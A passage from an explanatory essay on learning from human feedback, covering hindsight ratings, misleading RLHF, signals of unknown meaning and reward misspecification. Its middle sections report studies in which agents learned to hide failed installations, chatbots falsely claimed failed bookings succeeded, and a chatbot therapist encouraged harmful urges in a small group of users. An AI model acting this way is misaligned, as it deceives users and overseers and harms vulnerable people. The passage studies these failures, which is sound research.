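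Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with chatbots based on Llama-3-8B, half with each kind. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
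| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most to a developer because the immediate ratings did not distinguish the two chatbots. This is good evidence that people can be as satisfied with false advice as with true advice when they have no way to check it. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice, because the purchases were imaginary, the replies were prepared in advance and the study covered only ten scenarios. Each product also either met the requirement or didn't, which is much easier to simulate than the effect of advice about a marriage.

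Hindsight also has to reach far enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator sees $N$ steps of consequences, the difference in return that she judges by can still be wrong by up to

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible rewards. If a step is a day and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, a month of consequences cuts this limit by only about a quarter, while a year cuts it by 97%.

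The form of the question matters too. If the user with the visa question compared the two replies after her trip, the confident one would have been slightly better 70% of the time (10 against 8) and disastrous 30% of the time. Under the logistic rule with $\beta = 1$, she would choose it in 88% of the good cases and almost none of the bad ones, which is 62% overall. A learner fitted to these comparisons would still favour the confident reply, because a missed trip counts as one lost comparison, just as a slight inconvenience would. If she instead rated each reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down after the trip, the confident one would get 70% approval and the careful one 100%. The problem is smaller in Liang and colleagues' shop, where the chatbot could usually see whether a product met the requirement.

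### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Sometimes the outcome already exists when the person gives her rating, but she can't see it. An AI agent may browse the web, run commands and edit files, and then report back in two sentences. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what RLHF learns in this situation. The evaluator sees observations $\vec{o}$ of what really happened, $\vec{s}$, and forms a belief $B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})$ about the rest. If the observations follow from the events without chance, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns the return she would expect under that belief:

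$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}\,'} B(\vec{s}\,' \mid \vec{o})\, G(\vec{s}\,')$$

In their example, an agent installs software while the evaluator reads a log, and the agent can add a command that hides error messages. Using invented numbers, suppose a working installation is worth 10, a failed one −10, and a failed one with hidden errors −11 because the fault is harder to find. Half of all attempts fail. If the log shows a success, the evaluator believes it. If it shows nothing, she wonders whether the agent hid a failure or never tried.

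| What the agent does | True average | How it looks if she suspects a hidden failure 20% of the time | How it looks if she suspects one 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs, leaves errors visible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Installs, hides errors | −0.5 | 3.9 | −0.2 |
| Doesn't install | 0 | −2.2 | −10.5 |

A trusting evaluator teaches the agent to hide its failures, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. A very suspicious evaluator avoids this but punishes an agent that had good reason not to install anything. Suspicion can also lead to overjustification, in which the agent shows that it did the work by filling the log with details the evaluator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF prefers a suboptimal policy over an optimal one, the preferred policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both.

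If the learner knows what the evaluator can see and what she believes, it can partly correct for what she cannot see. In four small tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version given this knowledge found it in three. But a successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent hid errors, so the learner cannot find out from any number of her comparisons how much she minds the agent hiding them.

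Evaluators may also have all the information they need but too little time to check a reply. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to judge answers about a long text or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, the approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. On the programming task, the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose from 30% to 48%.

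The main evidence with real people that RLHF teaches models to mislead is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique for the ICLR 2026 conference, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They acknowledge that their evidence isn't comprehensive, and they point out that feedback from annotators differs in important ways from feedback from users. The critique does not affect the argument of Lang and colleagues, because that argument is mathematical, but it is unclear how often ordinary RLHF produces the effect.

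### Training on users' own reactions

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip.

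In another task, users talked to a chatbot therapist about urges such as drug use, and only some of them rewarded it for encouraging those urges. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their urges, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Feedback from the other 98% didn't prevent this, because a model that can tell users apart can please each kind separately. The average rating and general tests for sycophancy and toxicity would hardly show the problem.

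Williams and colleagues also had another model filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This stopped the false claims about bookings, but the chatbot then steered users away from booking. All the users were simulated, and some of their reactions were deliberately extreme. The researchers had cited the study by Wen and colleagues as supporting evidence from real people. Micah Carroll, one of the researchers, later co-wrote the critique of that study.

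Newer work confirms the point about hidden outcomes but finds that the rest applies less widely. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) fine-tuned small language models each night on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted, for up to a simulated year. In one version, the judge was a separate model that saw only the request and the user's reaction. An early form of this judge mistook polite resignation for approval, and three of its five runs collapsed. A later form first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. On a shopping task where users knew what they had received, four of its five runs stayed close for two weeks to a model that learned from true outcomes, but they had declined by day 60.

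In a customer-service task, users saw the conversation but not the database the agent was changing. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the user had thanked the agent. Reading reactions more accurately can't fix this, because the users didn't know the agent had failed.

### When an immediate rating is good enough

Developers have strong practical reasons to use immediate ratings, which cost them almost nothing, number in the millions, and come from people with real questions. Developers learn about outcomes late or never, and a bad holiday may have many causes besides the chatbot's advice. OpenAI still describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as often useful.

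As a rough calculation, suppose 20% of replies are failures and users spot half of them at once. If users give thumbs-up to good replies and unnoticed failures at the same rate, and never to failures they spot, 89% of the thumbs-ups go to good replies. Few labels in machine learning are much cleaner. This calculation ignores users who rate nothing or have no settled preference. But the other 11% of thumbs-ups all go to failures that users didn't notice, so training hard for thumbs-ups can make those failures more common.

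Immediate ratings are safest when the user can check the reply as she reads it, using knowledge that the chatbot didn't supply. For example, she can tell whether a joke is funny, whether an email sounds like her, or whether a formula gives the total she already has on paper. Immediate ratings are also more informative when the chatbot is honest. In the study with 200 shoppers, they tracked true benefit for the chatbot trained with hindsight (p = 0.0005) but were not significantly related to it for the other chatbot (p = 0.47). A developer can therefore find ratings reliable in a trial and then make them unreliable by training on them.

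Sycophancy seems to vary by subject. The programmer Simon Willison quotes figures that Anthropic published in 2026 about conversations in which people asked its chatbot Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Users can rarely check advice on these subjects on the spot, though the figures don't show that ratings caused the difference.

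Thumbs-down ratings can also mislead, even though OpenAI says they usually mean that something went wrong. In the booking task, the booking had gone wrong, but users gave a thumbs-down to the reply that told them so, and the chatbot learned to stop telling them.

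## Signals whose meaning the learner does not know

A learner can fairly safely assume that a thumbs-up expresses approval, though it may mislead the learner about whether the reply helped. With some signals, the learner can't assume even that much. For example, a person who can't move or speak may have to control a machine with the electrical activity of her brain, and the pattern that means "wrong" differs from person to person.

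Engineers usually deal with unknown signals by calibration, in which they tell the person what to mean, record a few hundred signals and train a classifier on them. In *The Open Vault Challenge* (2019), Grizou describes learning without calibration as a chicken-and-egg problem, because the learner must know what the signals mean to find out what the person wants, and must know what she wants to find out what the signals mean. A learner that works out what a teacher's silence means, as I-SABL does, avoids the problem because it already understands her rewards and punishments. The system in Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer's *Simultaneous Acquisition of Task and Feedback Models* (2011) could likewise start with known signs and learn new ones. Later work by the same group did without known signs.

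### Supposing each task in turn

The method rests on the assumption that the teacher is consistent. She is guiding the machine towards one goal, and she uses the same signal for the same thing throughout. The learner has a list of tasks she might have in mind, and does the following:

1. It supposes that one task on the list is the real one, and labels each of its past actions as right or wrong for that task.
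2. It gives each signal the label of the action it followed.
3. It checks whether the signals labelled "right" differ from those labelled "wrong".
4. It repeats this for every task and keeps the one that separates the signals most cleanly.

Suppose a teacher wants a robot to go to one of five doors, numbered from left to right along a corridor. After each move she makes one of two sounds, A or B. One means "correct" and the other "wrong", but the robot doesn't know which is which. It walks from door 5 to door 1 and back, and hears A after each of the four steps left and B after each of the four steps right.

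| Supposed goal | Sounds after steps that would be right | Sounds after steps that would be wrong | Steps that fit the best meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | A A A A | B B B B | 8 of 8, if A means "right" |
| Door 2 | A A A B | A B B B | 6 of 8, if A means "right" |
| Door 3 | A A B B | A A B B | 4 of 8, either way |
| Door 4 | A B B B | A A A B | 6 of 8, if B means "right" |
| Door 5 | B B B B | A A A A | 8 of 8, if B means "right" |

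If the teacher makes a mistake one time in ten, the two mismatches for door 2 make the odds 81 to 1 in favor of door 1, so the robot has learned a lot about the task without knowing any of the words.

The method also takes little computation. Ten different sounds can be sorted into "right" and "wrong" in 1,024 ways, which gives 5,120 combinations of sorting and door. The robot needs only five relabelled copies of its history, one for each door, because once it assumes a door, the meanings follow from the labels.

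### Which action settles the matter

Doors 1 and 5 both fit perfectly, and more walking won't help. "The goal is door 1 and A means right" and "the goal is door 5 and A means wrong" lead the robot to expect the same sound after every step. It has to do something else:

| Action | Expected if the goal is door 1 and A means "right" | Expected if the goal is door 5 and A means "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
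| Step left | Right, so A | Wrong, so A |
| Step right | Wrong, so B | Right, so B |
| Stand still at door 3 | Wrong, so B | Wrong, so A |
| Stand still at door 1 | Right, so A | Wrong, so A |

Standing still at door 3 is a mistake whichever door the teacher wants, so if she never errs, the sound that follows must mean "wrong". If she errs one time in ten, hearing it once gives odds of 9 to 1 that it means "wrong".

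A robot that already understood the sounds would instead take one step left, which would teach it a great deal. It would learn nothing by standing still at door 3, since it would already know that this was wrong. Grizou (2019), in *An intriguing AI paradigm*, argues more generally that finding the task and finding the meaning of the signals often require opposite actions. A learner therefore has to weigh both kinds of uncertainty.

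A robot that always acts on its best guess can get stuck here. Suppose it guesses door 5 when the teacher wants door 1. It walks to door 5 and stays there. The teacher makes the sound for "wrong" every time, but the robot takes it to mean "right", so nothing it hears contradicts its guess.

Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, in *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* (2014), built a planner that avoids this. For each action $a$ in each state $s$, it compares the signals that every pair of candidate tasks would lead it to expect:

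$$U(s,a) = -\sum_i \sum_j S_{ij}(s,a)\, p(\xi_i)\, p(\xi_j)$$

Here $p(\xi_i)$ is the current probability of task $i$, and $S_{ij}$ is how similar the expected signals are under tasks $i$ and $j$. $U$ is high where the expected signals differ between probable tasks. The learner heads for such places until one task's probability reaches 99%, and only then starts carrying out that task.

A test of this used recordings of real brain signals from ten people, with a limit of 400 steps. A learner that always followed the most probable task never identified a task. A learner that planned using only its uncertainty about the task also did poorly. The full planner was the fastest, and a learner that acted at random half the time did fairly well.

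### Signals that are never the same twice

Sounds A and B are easy to tell apart, but the brain signals that some systems use in place of button presses are noisy lists of numbers. The learner can't count matches as in the corridor, so for each candidate task it fits one bell-shaped distribution to the signals labelled "right" and another to those labelled "wrong". It then measures how much the two overlap with the Bhattacharyya coefficient $\rho$, which is 1 when they coincide and approaches 0 as they separate. If $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ are the averages of the two groups and both have the same covariance $\Sigma$, then

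$$\rho = e^{-D}, \qquad D = \tfrac{1}{8}(\mu_c-\mu_w)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_c-\mu_w)$$

The learner multiplies each task's weight by $1-\rho$ at every step.

Suppose each signal is a single number with a standard deviation of 1, averaging +1 for "right" and −1 for "wrong". The correct task labels every signal correctly, so $D$ is 0.5 and $1-\rho$ is 0.39. A task that mislabels a quarter of each group, as door 2 did, moves the averages to +0.5 and −0.5 and widens both groups, so $1-\rho$ falls to 0.07. The correct task gains on it by a factor of nearly 6 at each step.

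Four people tried the system without calibration. Each watched a cursor move on a five-by-five grid and silently judged every move, while the learner tried to work out which of the 25 squares was the target. One of the cursor's actions was to declare that it had arrived, which serves the same purpose as standing still in the corridor. Each person did five runs, and the learner found the right target in all 20, after an average of 85 steps (range 47 to 157). An ordinary calibration takes 300 to 600 examples before the person can control anything.

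After finding one target, the learner knows what the earlier signals meant and can use them as training data for the next target. In simulations on the clearest recordings, it found more than 20 targets in 400 steps.

### What skipping the calibration costs

These were short runs with one target each. *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials* (Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues, 2015) reports longer sessions with eight people, in which the target changed every time the cursor reached a destination. It also replaces the 2014 scoring rule, which had sometimes failed through overconfidence. The old rule recalculated the overlap from the whole history at each step and multiplied the results together, so early signals counted many times. Under the new rule, the learner predicts each signal from all the others and allows for more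 outliers.

The researchers then simulated what would have happened if the same people had calibrated first, using the signals from the session:

| Average over eight people, 500 steps | No calibration | Calibration first (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps spent on calibration | 0 | 202 |
| Steps until the first target | 165 | 306 |
| Correct targets reached | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| Wrong targets reached | 1.5 | 0.1 |

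Later targets took about 60 steps each. Iturrate and colleagues present the result as a success, and on speed it is, but 18% of the arrivals were at the wrong square, against about 2% with calibration. The faster system is probably better for someone choosing letters, who can delete a mistake, but probably not for someone steering a wheelchair. Results also varied widely between people. One reached 16 correct targets and 2 wrong ones, and another reached 2 of each.

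They suggest several reasons for the errors. The classifier is still unstable at the first targets, and a system that reaches more targets has more chances to go wrong. The system also sometimes moves the cursor to reduce its own uncertainty rather than to reach the target, which may confuse the person judging it. After a wrong arrival, the learner labels that stretch of signals according to the wrong target and reuses them, which does some lasting damage. For each person, over 90% of the labels were right, but three of the eight people still ended up with noticeably less accurate classifiers.

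### Spoken words, a vault and pointing

Before the group worked with brain signals, Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer had a robot arrange cubes in a pattern that only the teacher knew, in *Robot Learning Simultaneously a Task and How to Interpret Human Instructions* (2013). She could say any two words for "correct" and "incorrect", so "dog" and "cat" worked as well as "yes" and "no". Her words could also give guidance, such as "left". In simulations with recorded speech, the robot learned the pattern and what the words meant at the same time, and then learned a second pattern much faster. Unknown words helped even when the robot already understood some words.

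The vault demonstration uses the same idea with buttons. To open the vault, a user enters a four-digit code without pressing any digits. The screen colours some digits yellow and the rest grey, and she presses a button that stands for the colour of the digit she has in mind. The buttons are unmarked, and she alone decides which ones mean yellow.

In a simplified version of the vault, with two buttons and a user who makes no mistakes, keeping the buttons' meanings secret adds one press. If the meanings were known, the vault could identify one of ten digits in four presses by halving the list each time. If they are unknown, the first press gives no information about the digit, because every digit fits with one meaning of the button or the other. But that press ties each digit to one meaning, so four more presses are enough to identify both the digit and the meanings. The remaining three digits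 take four presses each, so the whole code takes 17 presses instead of 16. The real vault would need more, because it has more than two buttons and real users make mistakes. Grizou offers it as a puzzle for visitors and gives no success rates.

In *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) don't give the robot a list of candidate tasks. It doesn't know what a teacher's gestures mean, but it does have a reward function, feedback it understands, or both. Suppose a maze has 40 junctions and the teacher uses four gestures. Without the gestures, the robot has to learn the right turn at each junction separately. If it can see the gestures, it can try turning left a few times after one of them, find that the results are better than expected, and then turn left wherever it sees that gesture. This reduces 40 separate problems to roughly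 four. The gestures sped up learning and cut the number of teaching signals, both in simulation and on a real robot. The researchers also tested teachers who gave few instructions or wrong ones. The robot can cope with these because it has a separate way to check whether a turn was good.

### Interaction-grounded learning

The corridor robot needs a list of tasks, and the maze robot needs a reward it understands. Interaction-grounded learning tries to manage without either. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021), each round is separate. The learner sees a context $x$ and picks one of $K$ actions. The world then produces a reward $r$ of 0 or 1, which stays hidden, and a feedback vector $y$, which the learner does see. $y$ could be a gesture, a sound or a picture. With $R(x,a)$ for the chance that the hidden reward is 1, the learner looks for a policy whose average hidden reward

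$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim d_0 \times \pi}\,[R(x,a)]$$

comes close to that of the best policy in a given set. Here $d_0$ is the distribution that contexts come from.

This can't work without some assumption about how $y$ relates to $r$. Suppose a robot plays one of four songs to whoever comes into a room. Each person likes exactly one song and responds with a nod or a shrug. If nods are good, a robot that chooses at random succeeds 25% of the time and the best policy succeeds 100% of the time. If shrugs are good, the random robot succeeds 75% of the time, and the best policy, which always plays something the person dislikes, again succeeds 100% of the time. The responses fit both readings. The robot needs to know something more, for example that choosing at random usually fails, from which it can conclude that the response it gets less often when choosing at random is the good one.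 With only two songs, a random choice succeeds half the time under both readings, so that knowledge won't help.

The response also has to depend on whether the song was right, not only on which song it was. Suppose the robot's only feedback is a recording from a microphone that picks up the music as well as the person. The robot could decide that recordings of the first song are good. A policy that always plays the first song would then score 100%, just as the correct reading would, against 25% for random choice. Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* that earlier methods fail when the feedback contains the action, which is likely with brain signals and other interfaces. Their algorithm works however the feedback encodes the action, and they prove guarantees for it. This is possible because, if the robot compares only the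 occasions when it played the same song, the music can't explain why the recordings differ. Their large experiments used labelled datasets rather than people, whose feedback may be less regular.

### Reactions in ordinary language

The problem is milder for chatbots, because a language model already knows what most words mean and doesn't start from unknown signals like A and B. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) uses this knowledge to train a model on users' next messages, without asking them for ratings. The cycle repeats so that the model improves over time.

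The model may be sure of a meaning that a particular user doesn't intend, as when Kongsilp's early judge mistook polite resignation for approval. The corridor method suggests a check. Suppose a user often writes "OK, fine". The developer can look at her requests where the right answer is known and she could see whether she got it. If she wrote the phrase after 30% of the correct replies and 90% of the wrong ones, it triples the odds that a reply to her was wrong, whatever the phrase usually means.

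*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) did something similar with faces. People watched an agent whose performance decided how much money they received, and the system learned to link their expressions to the rewards. As a proof of concept, the researchers then used the same link to judge a robot's work on a sorting task. This is also calibration, but the person only has to watch. It depends on her reacting to the new task as she did to the old one, and people may frown less when no money is at stake.

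### When the most consistent reading is wrong

If the teacher in the corridor swaps her two sounds after the first walk and the robot repeats the walk, every door fits the sounds on 8 of the 16 steps, so the robot can't tell which door is the goal. Changing the goal causes a similar problem. Iturrate and colleagues say that users shouldn't switch targets while the cursor is moving, since the system may then take far longer to settle on one, and many of its labels may be wrong when it does.

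A teacher can also be consistent in a way the method doesn't allow for. The labels come from a feedback model in which "right" means the best action for the task. If the teacher instead grades each step against what the learner usually does, the robot eventually hears both of her sounds for the same step, because its usual behavior changes. So even a learner that assumes nothing about which signal means "yes" still assumes what the teacher is judging. It could instead label its history under several feedback models, but it would then have more hypotheses to separate.

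Tasks that mirror each other remain a problem wherever the learner has no action like standing still. Iturrate and colleagues also broke such ties using the fact that brain responses to errors have more power on average than responses to correct moves. Their learner multiplies each task's likelihood by the average power of the signals that would mean "wrong" under that task, divided by the average power of those that would mean "right". If errors have 20% more power, the correct task gets a factor of 1.2 and its mirror image 1/1.2, which favours the correct task by 1.44 to 1. That is enough to break a tie but not to outweigh much contrary evidence.

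The hardest failure to notice occurs when the real task is missing from the list of candidate tasks. Grizou's 2014 thesis, *Learning from Unlabeled Interaction Frames*, assumes that the list includes it, and *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, 2014) assumes that person and machine agree on which tasks are possible. Suppose the teacher wants door 2, but the robot considers only doors 1, 3 and 5. After the walk there and back, each of the three fits 6 of the 8 steps, and a few more signals will push one of them ahead. The probabilities are shares of a total, so they add up to 100% however badly every candidate fits.

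With buttons, a designer could set a minimum fit and treat 6 of 8 as suspicious if teachers normally err one time in ten. A minimum is much harder to set for brain signals. Grizou and colleagues call an absolute threshold meaningless because some people's signals are harder to classify than others'. A poor fit may mean that the person's signals are noisy, or that she wants something the designer never thought of.

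## How much a wrong reading costs and whether the right one can be learned

The harm from misreading feedback ranges from none to nearly total failure. Treating regret as reward usually did no harm on small grids, but mixing a little value into the reward could leave a learner stuck on a stepping stone forever. Researchers have looked for general conditions that distinguish harmless misreadings from harmful ones. Most of them study inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner infers a reward function from a person's behaviour. Their arguments also apply to feedback, because giving feedback is a kind of behaviour, but their experiments mostly use demonstrations.

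### Small errors in the model, large errors in the reward

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* proves that an arbitrarily small error in the learner's model of a person can lead the learner to infer a badly wrong reward. The proof covers any task with continuous actions and any set of recorded behaviour.

Suppose a person wants a cup either high or low and sets its height once, at 60 cm. Under the learner's model, the probability density at 60 cm is 0.02 per centimetre if she wants the cup high and 0.002 if she wants it low, so the learner concludes by 10 to 1 that she wants it high. But when she wants the cup low, one time in a thousand she picks a height inside a band a hundredth of a millimetre wide around 60 cm. Because the band is so narrow, this raises the actual density there to about 1 per centimetre, and the right conclusion is "low", by 50 to 1.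 The learner's model still describes 999 of every 1,000 of her choices correctly, and its Kullback–Leibler divergence from her actual behaviour is only about 0.005, where 0 is a perfect match.

The example works only because the quirk sits exactly where the data happen to be, and the proof uses the same trick. The researchers call this construction adversarial and think it unlikely in practice. They also prove a reassuring result for people without such quirks. If $\theta^*$ is the true setting of the reward and $\hat\theta$ the inferred one, then on average over possible data sets

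$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

where $D$ is the average divergence between the person and the model in the situations she visits. With $c = 0.5$ and $D = 0.005$, the squared error is at most 0.02, and a model twice as close halves that limit.

The constant $c$ comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. As the reward setting changes, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards everywhere by at least $c$. Roughly, once an action starts to become less likely as the setting rises, it can't become more likely again. The cup quirk violates this because the probability of 60 cm jumps for one wish only. Ordinary tasks can violate it too. The paper's example is a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when the reward setting is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

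The paper's experiments support the optimistic result. They simulated people who underestimated how often they would slip on a grid, or who cared too little about the future, and they recorded ten real people playing *Lunar Lander*. The error in the reward shrank as the model came closer to the person, which the theory alone would not have guaranteed. But the learner had to infer only one unknown number each time, such as the position of the landing pad, and it learned from a program trained to imitate the ten players rather than from the players themselves. The paper also bounds how much divergence a wrong discount factor can cause, but with five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500, which is too large to rule anything out.

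### Which errors a learner can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors are safe for a learner with unlimited data and no prior restriction on the reward. Their weaker standard of success requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true one, and their stricter standard also requires it to rank all other policies in the right order.

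| The learner assumes that the person | Right best policies if she really | Right ranking of all policies if she really |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes a best action | Does exactly that, and takes every best action sometimes | Never guaranteed |
| Follows the logistic rule on optimal Q-values | Takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Follows the same rule, with any $\beta$ |
| Maximises reward plus a bonus for varied actions | No simple description | Follows the same rule, with any size of bonus |

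Suppose a person at the junction takes the first route 30% of the time, the second 20% and the third 50%. A learner that assumes the logistic rule infers correctly that the third route is best. It also infers that the first route is better than the second, even though the first returns 2 and the second 6. This mistake does no harm until the third route is closed and the learner has to choose between the other two.

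The person guarding the wine glass broke the condition for getting the best policy right, even though it looks easy to meet. Her best option was to let the robot carry the glass, but she usually stepped in. An occasional mistake is tolerable, but one she makes more often than not reverses the conclusion.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose a person can have 10 now or 12 one step later, and her discount factor is 0.9. Waiting is worth 10.8 to her, and the logistic rule lets the learner recover the 0.8 difference from how often she waits. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.5 would infer a later prize of 21.6 to explain the same difference. Given a choice between that prize and 15, both available immediately, it would take the prize, though she would prefer the 15. Skalse and Abate find this result surprising, because researchers usually pick the discount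 factor somewhat arbitrarily. The models are also not robust to a wrong idea of how the world responds to actions, like that of the *Lunar Lander* players who flew as if gravity were weaker. Knowing something about the reward in advance can help. For example, if the reward is known to come from a single transition, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best.

These answers are all or nothing, so using a discount factor of 0.98 rather than 0.97 fails just as using 0.5 does. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies alike. A model is robust to a certain kind of person to within $\epsilon$ if every reward it could infer from her behaviour lies within $\epsilon$ of her true one. Her behaviour must also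 be possible under the model, and every reward the model could infer must lie within $\epsilon$ of the true one when its assumptions are correct. The paper concludes that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

Skalse and Abate also criticise the reassuring bound. It measures the plain distance between two sets of numbers, which can mislead. Rewards of 1 and 1,000 for reaching a door are far apart, though both send a robot through the door, while +0.01 and −0.01 are close together and send it in opposite directions. The bound also assumes that a single reward fits the data best, which they say fails in most real cases.

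The experiments and the pessimistic theorems are compatible because their learners have different amounts of freedom. A learner that only has to find a landing pad's position can't explain a player's clumsiness by attributing a strange goal to the player, but one that may choose any reward function can. A large neural reward model is closer to the second kind of learner, so the experiments are less reassuring about such models.

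### Options the person did not have

The learner also has to assume which options the person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that thinks she also considered a cheaper, fuller packet infers that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

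They sort such errors by how the two sets of options overlap and by whether the best option was available to the person. The table applies four of their five kinds of error to the junction. The last column gives the average return a robot lost in their simulations on grids with lava, compared with a robot that knew the person's real options.

| Routes she knew | Routes the robot thinks she knew | She picks | The robot concludes | Average loss in the simulations |
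|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Second and third | Third | Third beats second (true) | 0.04 |
| Second and third | All three | Third | Third beats both others (true) | −0.04 |
| First and second | All three | Second | Second beats first (true) and third (false) | 0.23 |
| First and second | Second and third | Second | Second beats third (false) | 2.06 |

Freedman and colleagues prove that the errors in the top two rows are harmless on average. If the person would choose the same thing from either set, swapping the sets turns any loss into an equal gain. Gains and losses therefore cancel when errors in both directions are equally likely, but they may not if the designer always errs in the same direction.

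In the last row, the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot considers, so the robot learns the opposite of the truth. The 2.06 comes from a few very large losses, the largest being 24.7, while the median loss was 0 for every kind of error. These results come from simulations with mostly random sets of options. In one case with a more realistic bias, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because "goal" suggests an end. She therefore walked through lava that a path ending elsewhere would have avoided, and the robot again learned a poor reward.

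Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, which makes the case in the last row less likely. The peanut example shows that this isn't always reliable. The robot assumed the larger set, but the shopper had noticed only one packet, so she still chose the worst option in the robot's set.

### A person who acts and a person who teaches

Someone who knows a robot is watching may act differently in order to teach it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether it is worse for the robot to take a teacher's actions at face value or to read a lesson into the actions of someone who is just doing the task.

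In their example, a robot is learning whether it may walk on the grass. Suppose the paths over grass and pavement are equally long, and the robot starts with a 50% chance that grass is allowed. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes it half the time, while a teacher always takes it to show the robot that it may. If grass is forbidden, both use the pavement. The robot then sees someone use the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it lowers the chance that grass is allowed to 33%. If it assumes the person is a teacher, it lowers the chance to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed.

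If the person was teaching, the 33% is in the right direction but too cautious. If she was only walking to the shops, the robot that expected a lesson may have ruled out the truth after one walk.

Milli and Dragan prove that the same ordering holds in any task where person and robot share the same payoff:

1. The robot that expects a teacher responds to a teacher as well as any robot can, so a literal-minded robot does no better with her.
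2. A teacher does at least as well with a literal-minded robot as a literal person does, since otherwise her teaching would be making things worse.
3. The literal-minded robot responds to a literal person as well as any robot can, so the robot that expects a teacher does no better with her.

A literal-minded robot with a teacher therefore never does worse than a teaching-minded robot with a literal person. Which robot to build can still depend on how many people teach. Suppose the literal-minded robot scores 90 with a teacher and 80 with a literal person, while the teaching-minded robot scores 100 with a teacher and 40 with a literal person. The teaching-minded robot then does better on average if more than 80% of people teach. The literal-minded robot is safer in the sense that its worst case is better.

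Data from real people favour the literal-minded robot more strongly. Sixty online workers walked through grids where each of three tile colours was either safe or dangerous. The researchers told some of them that another person would learn from their path and that they would earn a bonus based on how well that learner did. The literal-minded robot inferred the colours at least as accurately as the teaching-minded robot in both groups, though its lead with the people who were trying to teach was not significant. The teaching model was the better description of only 70% of those people. In simulation, that mixture cut the teaching-minded robot's accuracy by ten points, to 90%, which would still have left it ahead. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the teaching model in ways nobody has identified.

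Both robots here treat what a person does as evidence about what she wants and differ only in how much they infer from it, so this doesn't support treating praise as reward to be collected.

### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal wishes

If so much depends on the feedback model, the obvious answer is to learn it from data along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that data alone can't do this. Take a person who always drinks tea when she could have coffee. The argument goes like this:

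1. Her behaviour comes from two things nobody can see, which are what she wants and how she turns wants into choices. They call the second her planner.
2. For any set of wants, some planner produces exactly her behaviour. She may want tea and choose well, or want coffee and always choose the worst option. Or she may not care, and take tea out of habit.
3. These accounts predict the same choice in every situation, so the learner can't separate them by watching her longer or in new places, even if it already knows everything she would ever do.
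4. The learner therefore needs some other reason to prefer one account, and the usual one is simplicity.
5. Simplicity doesn't favour the sensible account.

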